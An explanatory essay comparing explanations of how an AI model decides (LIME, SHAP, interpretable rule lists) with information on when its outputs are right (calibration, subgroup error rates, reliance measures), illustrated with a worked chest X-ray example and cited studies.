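# Explaining how an AI decides versus explaining when it is right

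## What a person taking AI advice needs to know

In AI-advised decision making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person decides whether to act on it. Judges in many American courts see a risk score before they decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Doctors get software alerts about hospital patients who may be in danger, and lenders see predictions of who will repay. The person must make the final decision before anyone knows the *ground truth*, the true answer or outcome that the AI's output should match.

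Widely used software of this kind can still give poor advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. Doctors could have overlooked the patients it missed by taking the lack of an alert as reassurance, or overlooked those it caught because they had grown tired of its alerts and ignored them.

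*Over-reliance* means following AI advice that one should have rejected, and *under-reliance* means rejecting advice that one should have followed. Most researchers hope for *complementary performance*, in which human and AI together do better than either does alone, but it is rare. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI beat people without it by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 results that also covered the AI working alone, the pair fell about a third of a standard deviation short of whichever party did better alone. Results varied widely between experiments, but the same team had found the same pattern in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI. Users could have closed that gap by always following the stronger party, so they make mistakes when they decide case by case whom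 to follow.

### An AI that reads chest X-rays

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 of them from patients who have a certain disease. It flags some images as showing the disease and clears the rest. Fixed scanners took 800 of the images, and portable scanners, which staff wheel to the bedside, took the other 200.

| Images | AI's output | Number | Disease present | Disease absent | Output right |
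|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Flag | 230 | 160 | 70 | 70% |
| | Clear | 770 | 40 | 730 | 95% |
| 200 from portable scanners | Flag | 80 | 30 | 50 | 37.5% |
| | Clear | 120 | 10 | 110 | 92% |
| 800 from fixed scanners | Flag | 150 | 130 | 20 | 87% |
| | Clear | 650 | 30 | 620 | 95% |

The AI is right on 890 of the 1,000 images, or 89%, but that figure is of little use to a doctor looking at a flagged image. Disease is present in 70% of flagged images overall, in 87% of those from a fixed scanner, and in only 37.5% of those from a portable one.

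The table gives the *joint distribution* of the AI's output and the ground truth: how often each combination of the two occurs, overall or within a kind of case. Weather forecasters have worked with the idea for decades. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, based the checking of forecasts on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, in what Glahn (2004) calls a landmark paper. One way to break the distribution up suits the doctor's position. With *f* for the forecast and *x* for what happens,

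p(f, x) = p(x | f) × p(f).

In the X-ray case, the AI flags 23% of images, and 70% of those show disease, so 16% of all images are both flagged and diseased. The same 16% can be calculated from the 20% of patients who have the disease, 80% of whom the AI flags. The doctor sees a flag and wants to know whether the patient has the disease, so the relevant number is the 70%, not the 80%.

People easily confuse the share of cases a test catches with how often its positive results are right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) retells a well-known example from breast cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women have cancer, so a positive result is right only about 7% of the time. Even physicians often answer 80% when asked how often a positive result is right. The invented X-ray AI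 is almost identical to the mammogram in accuracy, catching 80% of the sick and clearing 91% of the healthy. Its flags are right about ten times as often because one in five of its patients has the disease.

Some models attach a probability to each output. These probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the outputs are correct, so that about 80% of the cases given 80% turn out true. Probabilities can be calibrated over all cases together but not within particular groups. If the X-ray AI printed "70%" beside every flag, that figure would be calibrated over all 230 flags, but far too high for portable-scanner images and too low for the others.

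### Two questions about one flag

A doctor may ask why an AI flagged an image. The answer lies in the model's *decision rule*, which maps the features of a case to an output. Designers usually convey part of that rule with a *feature attribution*, which scores each feature's contribution to one output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. On an X-ray, the result might be a coloured overlay, brightest over a patch at the base of the left lung.

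The doctor may also ask how often such a flag is right. The answer comes from the joint distribution. *Reliability information* is anything that conveys part of that distribution to the user, such as an error rate, a calibrated probability or a description of where the AI fails.

A person can know how an AI decides without knowing when it is right, and the reverse is also true. A hospital could know every number inside a model without ever having compared its outputs with a confirmed diagnosis. It could also keep a full record of when a model was right or wrong, even if nobody can see inside that model. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction and suggests that explanations could convey the joint distribution of recommendation and ground truth, whereas LIME and SHAP describe only the decision rule.

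The answer to the second question depends largely on what "such" means. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists several things on which a user might base an expectation about the AI. The crudest is the AI's overall past performance. A user who relies on that alone will either always follow the AI or always follow their own judgment, and can never do better than whichever they follow. Considering features of the case makes it possible to do better. In Fok and Weld's example, experienced photographers leave the camera's automatic exposure on for most pictures but override it for snowy landscapes, where they know it errs. The AI's own recommendation can also be informative if its errors are mostly in one direction.

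The X-ray doctor can use both. If all errors are equally serious and the doctor has no other information, the best strategy is to accept every clearance, accept flags on images from fixed scanners and reject flags on images from portable ones. This gives the right answer on 910 images, compared with 890 for a doctor who always follows the AI.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

That strategy still leaves 90 errors. In 20 of them, the AI flagged a healthy patient's fixed-scanner image and the doctor accepted the flag. The doctor did not over-rely on the AI in those cases, because at the time they looked no different from the 130 in which the flag was right. The only sure way to avoid the 20 errors was to reject all 150 flags, which would have sent 130 sick people home. Following advice that is 87% likely to be right is a good decision even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

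Decision analysts treat it as elementary that a good decision can turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards as saying that "A decision is therefore a bet", to be judged by the stakes and the odds. In the comments on Jessica Hullman's December 2023 blog post about explainable AI, the statistician Andrew Gelman gave the example of an even-odds bet that a fair die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4. Anyone should take that bet, even though they will lose it one time in three.

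Whether to act on an AI's flag depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do, as well as on the chance *p* that the flag is right. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed disease does *k* units. Acting on the flag has an expected harm of 1 − p, and ignoring it has an expected harm of k × p, so acting is better whenever *k* exceeds (1 − p)/p. For a portable-scanner flag, that threshold is 0.625/0.375, or about 1.7. A doctor who thinks a missed case is twice as bad as a needless follow-up should therefore act on such a flag, even though it is probably false.

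People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision, from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, though they knew the odds in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found a clear effect, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

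Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes have fair uses. If nobody knows what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. People can also learn the odds from outcomes over a series of similar cases. The X-ray table records such outcomes. The next doctor needs its 20 false flags from fixed scanners to work out the 87%, even though they don't show that any doctor made a mistake.

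### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments nonetheless grade users by outcomes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the typical definition of over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI output; under-reliance is rejecting correct output. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and find two faults in it. Users can't know whether their reliance is appropriate until they see the outcome, and identical cases can be graded differently. Suppose two loan applicants have the same features and the AI predicts that both will repay. If a lender accepts both predictions and one applicant defaults, the lender's reliance counts as inappropriate for that applicant but appropriate for the other. Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate when the user follows the AI wherever one would expect it to do better than the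 user.

Several measures are in common use. The simplest leave correctness out. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define the agreement fraction as the share of a user's decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user goes over to the AI's answer. Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced a more refined pair in 2023, for experiments in which people answer first on their own and then see the advice:

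- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI right, the share in which the user switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the user was right at first and the AI wrong, the share in which the user stays with the right answer.

The ideal score is 1 on both relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Both measures exclude cases where the user and the AI agree from the start because, as von Felten and colleagues explain, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or merely thought the same. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 reported over-reliance, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR.

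These refinements still have the original fault. Suppose the doctor reads the fixed-scanner images first and disagrees with 30 of the AI's flags. The AI is right on 24 of them, but the doctor has no way to tell those from the other six. The doctor does best by switching to the AI's answer all 30 times. That gives a perfect RAIR, 24 out of 24, and the worst possible RSR, 0 out of 6.

Another flawed test says that users rely too much on a system if they accept its advice more often than it is right. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists this among rival signs of excessive reliance, and notes that researchers have not agreed on a correct rate of acceptance. A doctor who accepts every fixed-scanner flag fails this test, because only 87% of the flags are right. But a doctor who passed it by accepting 87% of the flags at random and rejecting the rest would be right about 77% of the time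 instead of 87%.

Guo and colleagues observe that outcome grading can even lead people to confuse under-reliance with over-reliance. A doctor who overrides the AI on 80 of the 1,000 images, 60 times wrongly, makes 150 errors, while the AI alone would have made 110. This doctor would have done better by following the AI more often. Yet 90 of the 150 errors are AI mistakes that the doctor accepted, so counting outcomes makes over-reliance look like the main problem.

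Outcome counts are informative when researchers compare groups. If two groups see the same cases, and one rejects more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, then over enough cases that group has been better at telling right advice from wrong. The counts are also fair where users could have checked the answer themselves when they decided.

Guo and colleagues propose measuring a person's *reliance level*, the probability that the person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from their own. This measure does not depend on how single cases turn out. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who knows the odds and uses all the available information perfectly. Anyone above that level over-relies, and anyone below it under-relies. The method suits choices between two answers better than estimates on a scale. It also requires the person's own first judgement,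 which 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected in at least part of their work.

Suppose that, besides the 30 disputed fixed-scanner flags, the doctor disputes 40 flags from portable scanners, ten of which are right. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the 30 and the doctor's own judgement on the 40, and is right on 54 of the 70. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 30 in 70, or 43%. A doctor who follows all 70 flags is right on 34. Guo and colleagues call the shortfall of 20 *reliance loss*, the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. (They then divide it by what the ideal decision-maker gains over the better of human and AI alone.) A second doctor also follows 30 of the 70 flags, but picks them without regard to the scanner. This doctor has the appropriate reliance level but is still right on only about 35, and the shortfall is *discrimination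 loss*, the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases. Advice to trust the AI less would, at best, raise the first doctor's score to the second's, a gain of about one correct answer. Both doctors need to know that flags on portable-scanner images are mostly false.

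## The case for showing how the model decides

A hospital can't tell its doctors that flags on portable-scanner images are mostly false until someone has compared those flags with confirmed diagnoses. A doctor might notice the problem sooner by seeing what the model responded to. A doctor who sees that the word "portable" in a corner of the image raised the score knows enough medicine to be suspicious.

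*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for reading X-rays. Its developers, Zech and colleagues, found that it was using the word "portable", which identified the type of equipment rather than anything about the patient's body.

The best-known argument for feature attributions comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. In its example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and a doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and lack of fatigue counted against it. People usually know something about the field they work in, so they can reject an answer if the reasons behind it are bad, even for a single case and without error statistics.

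Ribeiro and colleagues add that error statistics can mislead. Developers usually test a model on a held-back part of the data they collected for training, and those data may contain clues that will be missing in real use. In one dataset, patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the answer the model had to predict. A model that used these numbers would have done well in any test on those data but badly in practice. A user who saw "patient ID" among the reasons for a prediction would have spotted the fault at once.

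### How LIME works

LIME can explain any model that accepts a case and returns a score, because it never looks inside. It has four steps:

1. **Perturb the case.** The software divides the case into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many copies, each with some parts deleted or greyed out.
2. **Query the model.** The model scores every copy.
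3. **Weight by nearness.** Copies that keep more of the original count for more. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ determines how quickly the weight falls.
4. **Fit a small linear model.** The software picks a few parts and gives each a number, so that adding up the numbers of the parts present in a copy comes as close as possible to the model's score for that copy. Those numbers are the explanation.

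Suppose a model scores chest X-rays from 0 to 1 for a disease. One image shows a portable-scanner mark and an opacity, a pale patch on the lung that can be a sign of the disease. The model scores this image 0.90, but would give 0.50 with the opacity alone, 0.20 with the mark alone and 0.10 with neither.

There are only four versions of this image, so LIME can run the model on all of them. If each deletion halves a version's weight, the best-fitting linear model gives the opacity 0.60 and the mark 0.30. These and the linear model's starting value of −0.03 add up to 0.87, slightly less than the actual score from the model being explained. If all four versions had equal weight, the opacity would get 0.55 and the mark 0.25. The explanation therefore depends on σ, which the user has to choose.

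### How SHAP works

SHAP removes some of this freedom. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took its central formula from game theory, where Shapley values divide credit among the members of a group. Here the members are the features, and the credit is the difference between the model's score for this case and its average score, or *base value*. Feature *i* receives

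φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature *i*. f(S) is the score when the model knows only the features in S, so the second bracket is the rise in the score when feature *i* joins them. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. A Shapley value is therefore the average rise that a feature brings, over every order in which the features could arrive.

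Take 0.10 as the base value in the X-ray example. With two features there are two orders:

| Order of arrival | Rise from the opacity | Rise from the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Mark first | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.80, exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*. They also require that a missing feature get a value of zero, and that a feature's value never fall if the model changes so that the feature counts for at least as much as before. They show that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual settings do not produce Shapley values, but one particular weighting of the copies does.

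Real models have many more features, and the number of groups doubles with each added feature. Twenty features make more than a million groups, so in practice the software samples them. Most models also can't score a case with a feature missing. SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the resulting scores, usually assuming that the features are independent.

A radiologist who knows that the scanner mark is not a medical sign now has a reason to doubt the score of 0.90. But subtracting the mark's 0.25 would not correct the score, because that leaves 0.65 and the model gives 0.50 for the opacity alone. The difference arises because the two signs together raise the score by 0.30 more than their separate effects combined, and SHAP assigns half of this extra to each sign.

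The radiologist's doubt would have been justified in the hospital with 1,000 X-rays. There, 20% of patients had the disease regardless of scanner, but the AI flagged 40% of images from portable scanners and 19% of the others. A model that relied on the scanner mark would produce this pattern. With attributions, the radiologist could have suspected the problem before anyone compiled the table.

The model learned from past outcomes, but LIME and SHAP use only its scores, so the mark would get 0.25 whether all the patients with such images turned out to be ill or none did. The judgement that the mark is a bad reason comes entirely from the radiologist, who could be wrong. If a hospital used portable scanners mainly for its sickest patients, the mark would be real evidence of disease.

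### The first tests of LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues first checked whether LIME describes models correctly. They trained simple models that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features a correct explanation should include. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. They then tested whether explanations help people judge a model.

In one experiment, people chose between two programs that sorted texts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The first had learned from old internet discussion posts full of accidental clues. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Before training the second program, the researchers removed many such clues by hand. The first program classified 94.0% of held-back posts correctly, against 88.6% for the second. But on 1,638 web pages about the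 two subjects, the first was right 57.3% of the time, against 69.0% for the second.

The researchers then showed online workers how both programs had treated a handful of documents, with up to six important words marked in each, and asked which program would do better in the real world. Each of the four conditions had 100 workers, and in all four they were good at picking the second program, even though the first was more accurate on the held-back posts.

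This is good evidence that a model's reasons can reveal a fault that its error rate doesn't. It doesn't show how much the explanations helped beyond reading the documents, because workers in all four conditions saw some kind of explanation. The error rate they outdid was also misleading. Accuracy on the web pages would have shown which model was better, but developers often have to choose a model before they have data like that.

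For a second experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to label a picture "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students answered questions about the classifier, then answered them again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

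| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as something it might be using | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The students also didn't see a good classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations lower trust only where trust is undeserved. And relying on snow is an easy fault to recognize, because everyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf.

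In both experiments people judged a whole model, whereas a doctor with a flagged X-ray has to judge one output. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested trust in single predictions, but with simulated users. They labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. Simulated users with LIME were better at spotting untrustworthy predictions than those with other kinds of explanation. However, a correct prediction could count as untrustworthy and a wrong one as trustworthy, so the test measured whether users could tell what a prediction depended on, not whether they could tell when it was correct.

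### Predicting low blood oxygen during surgery

Medical researchers soon tried attributions with real doctors. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, trained a model on the records of about 50,000 operations to predict when a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. The display showed the risk and SHAP-style reasons for it. In one example, the odds of a drop in the next five minutes were 2.4 times the usual odds. High body mass multiplied them by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4 and other factors by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplied them by 0.75. An anaesthetist can't change a patient's weight during an operation but can often do something about shallow breathing. Supporters of attributions see this as a second advantage, because doctors can use the reasons to decide what to do as well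 as whether to believe the warning.

Five anaesthetists reviewed recorded operations and estimated the risk that the patient's oxygen would fall, in 198 cases before surgery began and at 523 moments during surgery. Each had the model's help on about half the tasks. The researchers scored the estimates by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a case where oxygen falls gets a higher estimate than a case where it doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

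| Task | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with risk and reasons | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The help made a clear difference, but the study can't show that the reasons contributed to it. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues object in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that no anaesthetist saw the model's risk estimate without the reasons. Their own experiment on fraud detection made that comparison and found no benefit from explanations. An anaesthetist who ignored the reasons and copied the model's number would have scored 0.83 before surgery, better than the 0.76 that the group achieved with both the number and the reasons. Lundberg and colleagues themselves point out that when the doctors moved away from the model's estimate, they were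 more likely to be wrong than right. If the reasons had helped them tell its good estimates from its bad ones, one would expect the opposite.

Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, find that SHAP is nevertheless now the dominant way to explain such models, although there is still no standard way to evaluate the explanations.

### When explanations disagree

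Users can check a model's reasons only if the explanation gives them correctly, but different methods often give different reasons for the same output. LIME and SHAP gave slightly different numbers for the invented X-ray, though both ranked the opacity first. Explanations of real cases often disagree more. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% had often run into explanations that disagreed. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

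The same researchers compared six methods on four datasets. How much the methods agreed depended heavily on the kind of data. On photographs, the image patches that LIME and a version of SHAP picked out overlapped by 95%. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave a word the same rank less than 10% of the time, even among the eleven words they rated highest.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 practitioners, about half of them from the first group, which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In about a third of the answers, practitioners based their choice on a method's theory or how recently it was published. In another third, they chose whichever explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition undermines the argument for showing reasons, because a user who picks the explanation that looks most sensible will seldom find out that a model is using a foolish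 reason.

Even a single explanation method can give different reasons for the same answer if the model changes. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five types of model on each of 24 datasets and examined cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two models, the explanation method SHAP ranked the features very differently (a rank correlation below 0.5). Among criminal defendants whom two models both rated high-risk, one model relied most on prior convictions and the other on age.

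Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, so SHAP may be right even when it gives different reasons for each. But a defendant who is told "because of your age" learns something about the model the court bought, and another model could have given the same rating for a different reason.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin agrees that people should see how a model decides but rejects explanations like LIME's, which approximate a complicated model with a simpler one. Rudin argues that such "explanations must be wrong" at least some of the time. If the simple model always matched the complicated one, nobody would need the complicated one. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

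Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps that highlight the parts of a husky photograph an image classifier used. One explains why the picture might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute, but they look almost the same. The maps don't show how the classifier used those parts.

Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can read in full. One example predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, and this is the entire model:

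- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm found these rules by searching for the best balance between few errors and few rules. On data from Broward County, Florida, they are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use widely. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret.

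A judge who reads the short model can see at once that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A simple model also reduces clerical mistakes because staff have fewer entries to type. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Most researchers assume that readable models are less accurate, and Lundberg and Lee give this as a reason for developing SHAP. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least for data with meaningful features such as age and prior offences. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped more, because it led the team to mistakes in the data. Rudin's case is weaker for images and text. Rudin accepts that deep networks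 have a large advantage in computer vision, though designers may be able to make parts of them interpretable without losing accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that a model with five to ten features could handle text.

Readable models solve the problem of unfaithful explanations, but the four rules alone don't show how often a prediction of arrest comes true. Rudin could say that the rules match COMPAS only because researchers had compared both with arrest records. Another model in the same paper, a points score for re-arrest within three years, lists a risk beside each total, such as 73.1% for two points. If those risks are calibrated, a judge using this score can see both how it reaches a prediction and how often such predictions come true.

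### Other uses of explanations

People also want explanations for reasons other than deciding whether to follow one piece of advice. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied what 32 members of the public wanted from explanations of AI. The participants' purposes included detecting bias, learning from the AI and improving the outcome it predicts. For instance, someone selling a house might use an explanation of its estimated price to work out how to raise that price.

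Developers use explanations to debug models. Ribeiro and colleagues gave online workers LIME's explanations of the worse religion classifier and asked them to strike out words that shouldn't matter. The workers knew nothing about machine learning and never saw the test web pages. After three rounds, which took a total of about 11 minutes, the retrained classifiers did much better on those pages.

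People also need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. Knowing that a score is wrong for 30% of defendants doesn't help a defendant show that their own is wrong, but a list of the inputs might reveal a mistyped criminal record. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes determined who got bail. However, a misleading explanation could lead a defendant to challenge the wrong input, and Rudin notes that European data protection rules leave it unclear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

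Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody outside the company that sells a model can inspect it. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Rudin proposes barring companies from selling secret or unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

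## The case for showing how outputs and true outcomes go together

A doctor who can read a model in full still doesn't know how likely its flag is to be right, because that depends on how often such flags have been right before. Supporters of reliability information therefore want designers to tell users how likely an output is to be right, or at least what that likelihood varies with.

Feature attributions don't show how a model's outputs and true outcomes go together. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a model's decision boundary, between the cases it flags and those it clears, from its *error boundary*, between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Users need to know the error boundary to decide when to override the model. Most explanations come from the decision boundary, as *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues,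 2022) points out.

Probabilities also suit users who weigh harms differently, which simple advice to trust or distrust the AI cannot do. Acting is worthwhile when the chance of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is again the harm of a missed disease relative to a false alarm. In the hospital with 1,000 X-rays, disease is present in 8% of the portable-scanner images that the AI clears and in 5% of the fixed-scanner ones. A doctor who sets *k* at 15 has a threshold of about 6%, and should follow up the first group but not the second. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, give an example from cancer diagnosis where *k* is 100. A doctor who used that value would have a threshold of about 1%, and should follow up both groups.

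### Probabilities as explanations

In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman calls it "ironic" that researchers often leave uncertainty out of explainable AI. Hullman thinks an explanation should help someone make a decision. It can do this directly by giving information about the truth, such as the probability that a prediction is correct. It can also help indirectly, as when an attribution lets people compare the model's use of the features with their own understanding of the subject.

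*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes judging explanations by how much they improve decisions. Researchers would first specify the user's possible actions, the possible true outcomes and a score for each combination of the two. They would then compare people's average scores with and without the explanation. By this standard, "87% of flags like this one are right" could be a better explanation than a list of features.

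Bhatt and colleagues call uncertainty a form of transparency, because the reasons for a model's output may not reveal that the output is wrong or that the model lacks the information to answer. In *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, Dorsch and Moll (2024) give the everyday example of a doctor who explains a choice of treatment by saying that they were confident in the diagnosis. They want AI systems to give reasons and counterfactuals (changes to the case that would have changed the output) as well as confidence. They also quote the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to come with enough information for users to understand the systems' "capabilities and limitations". Error rates fit that wording at least as well as attributions do.

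A probability can't replace reasons when a defendant wants to contest a score. But for a doctor deciding whether to accept a flag, whether the probability is calibrated matters much more than whether it counts as an explanation. Bhatt and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated model gives its users false information about its uncertainty.

### From overall accuracy to single cases

Designers can convey the joint distribution coarsely or finely. A doctor looking at a flagged image from a portable scanner might see any of these:

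| Form | What the doctor might see |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Right on 89% of images |
| Outputs against outcomes | 160 of 230 flags right, 730 of 770 clearances right |
| Error rates by kind of case | 30 of 80 flags right on portable-scanner images |
| Calibrated probability | Chance of disease: 38% |
| Worded description | Most flags on portable-scanner images are false alarms |
| Similar past cases | The ten most similar images, four of them from patients with the disease |

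**Overall accuracy.** Developers run the AI on cases with known outcomes and count how often it is right. The X-ray AI's 89% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that cleared everybody would score 80%. The figure also doesn't show how many errors are false alarms and how many are missed illnesses. Another AI could reach 89% by flagging only 90 patients, all of them ill, and missing the other 110 ill patients. Of the patients it cleared, 12% would be ill. Even so, Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that a summary of accuracy can help people who have *private knowledge*, which is information about a case that the AI lacks. If they learn that the AI is weak, they can give their own information more weight.

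Counting how often each output occurs with each true outcome gives four numbers, which are enough to distinguish these two AIs. The doctor can use them to work out the 70% for flags and the 95% for clearances, but they don't distinguish one flag from another.

**Error rates by kind of case.** Counting the same way within each group separates the 37.5% for portable scanners from the 87% for fixed ones. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends that developers report results for clinically relevant subgroups and say where predictions are less reliable. A group's rate is still an average over different cases. The 150 flags on fixed-scanner images, for example, may include both unmistakable disease and faint shadows.

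Many models give each case a score between 0 and 1, which can distinguish obvious signs of disease from faint ones. To check whether the scores are **calibrated probabilities**, developers sort cases with known outcomes into bins by score, then compare the average score in each bin with the share of patients who had the disease. If only 70% of the cases that score about 0.9 have it, the software can display 70% instead. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between score and share across the bins, weighted by the number of cases in each.

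As Bhatt and colleagues note, probabilities can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. The *Brier score* reveals this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where disease counts as 1 and no disease as 0, so lower is better. Three ways of labeling the hospital's 1,000 images all have a calibration error of zero:

| Chance of disease shown to the doctor | Brier score |
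|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | 0.160 |
| 70% for flags, 5% for clearances | 0.087 |
| A separate figure for each output and scanner type | 0.074 |

A single probability also doesn't show how firmly the data support it. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, trained 1,000 models on random resamples of the same heart disease records. One patient's predicted risk averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across the models. Another's averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. Kompa and colleagues would seek more information about the second patient before deciding.

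This instability can change what a patient should do. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who wants a biopsy if the risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The fitted model estimates a risk of 5.1%, but the average over the plausible versions of the model is 4.7%, which favours no biopsy.

Kompa and colleagues think medical AI should be able to say "I don't know". In one scheme they describe, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and α for abstaining. A model should then abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds α. If α is 0.2, the X-ray AI would abstain only on the 80 portable-scanner images it now flags. The total penalty would fall from 110 to 76, with 60 from the remaining errors and 16 from the 80 abstentions. But abstaining can also hide useful information from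 the doctor, in this case that those 80 patients are nearly twice as likely to be ill as the average patient.

Another method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set contains both "disease" and "healthy", the doctor knows that the prediction is inconclusive. But the 90% rate is an average over all patients, and Kompa and colleagues explain that no such method can, in general, guarantee it for each patient. They compare this to telling someone the average survival rate for their cancer instead of the rate for people who share their characteristics.

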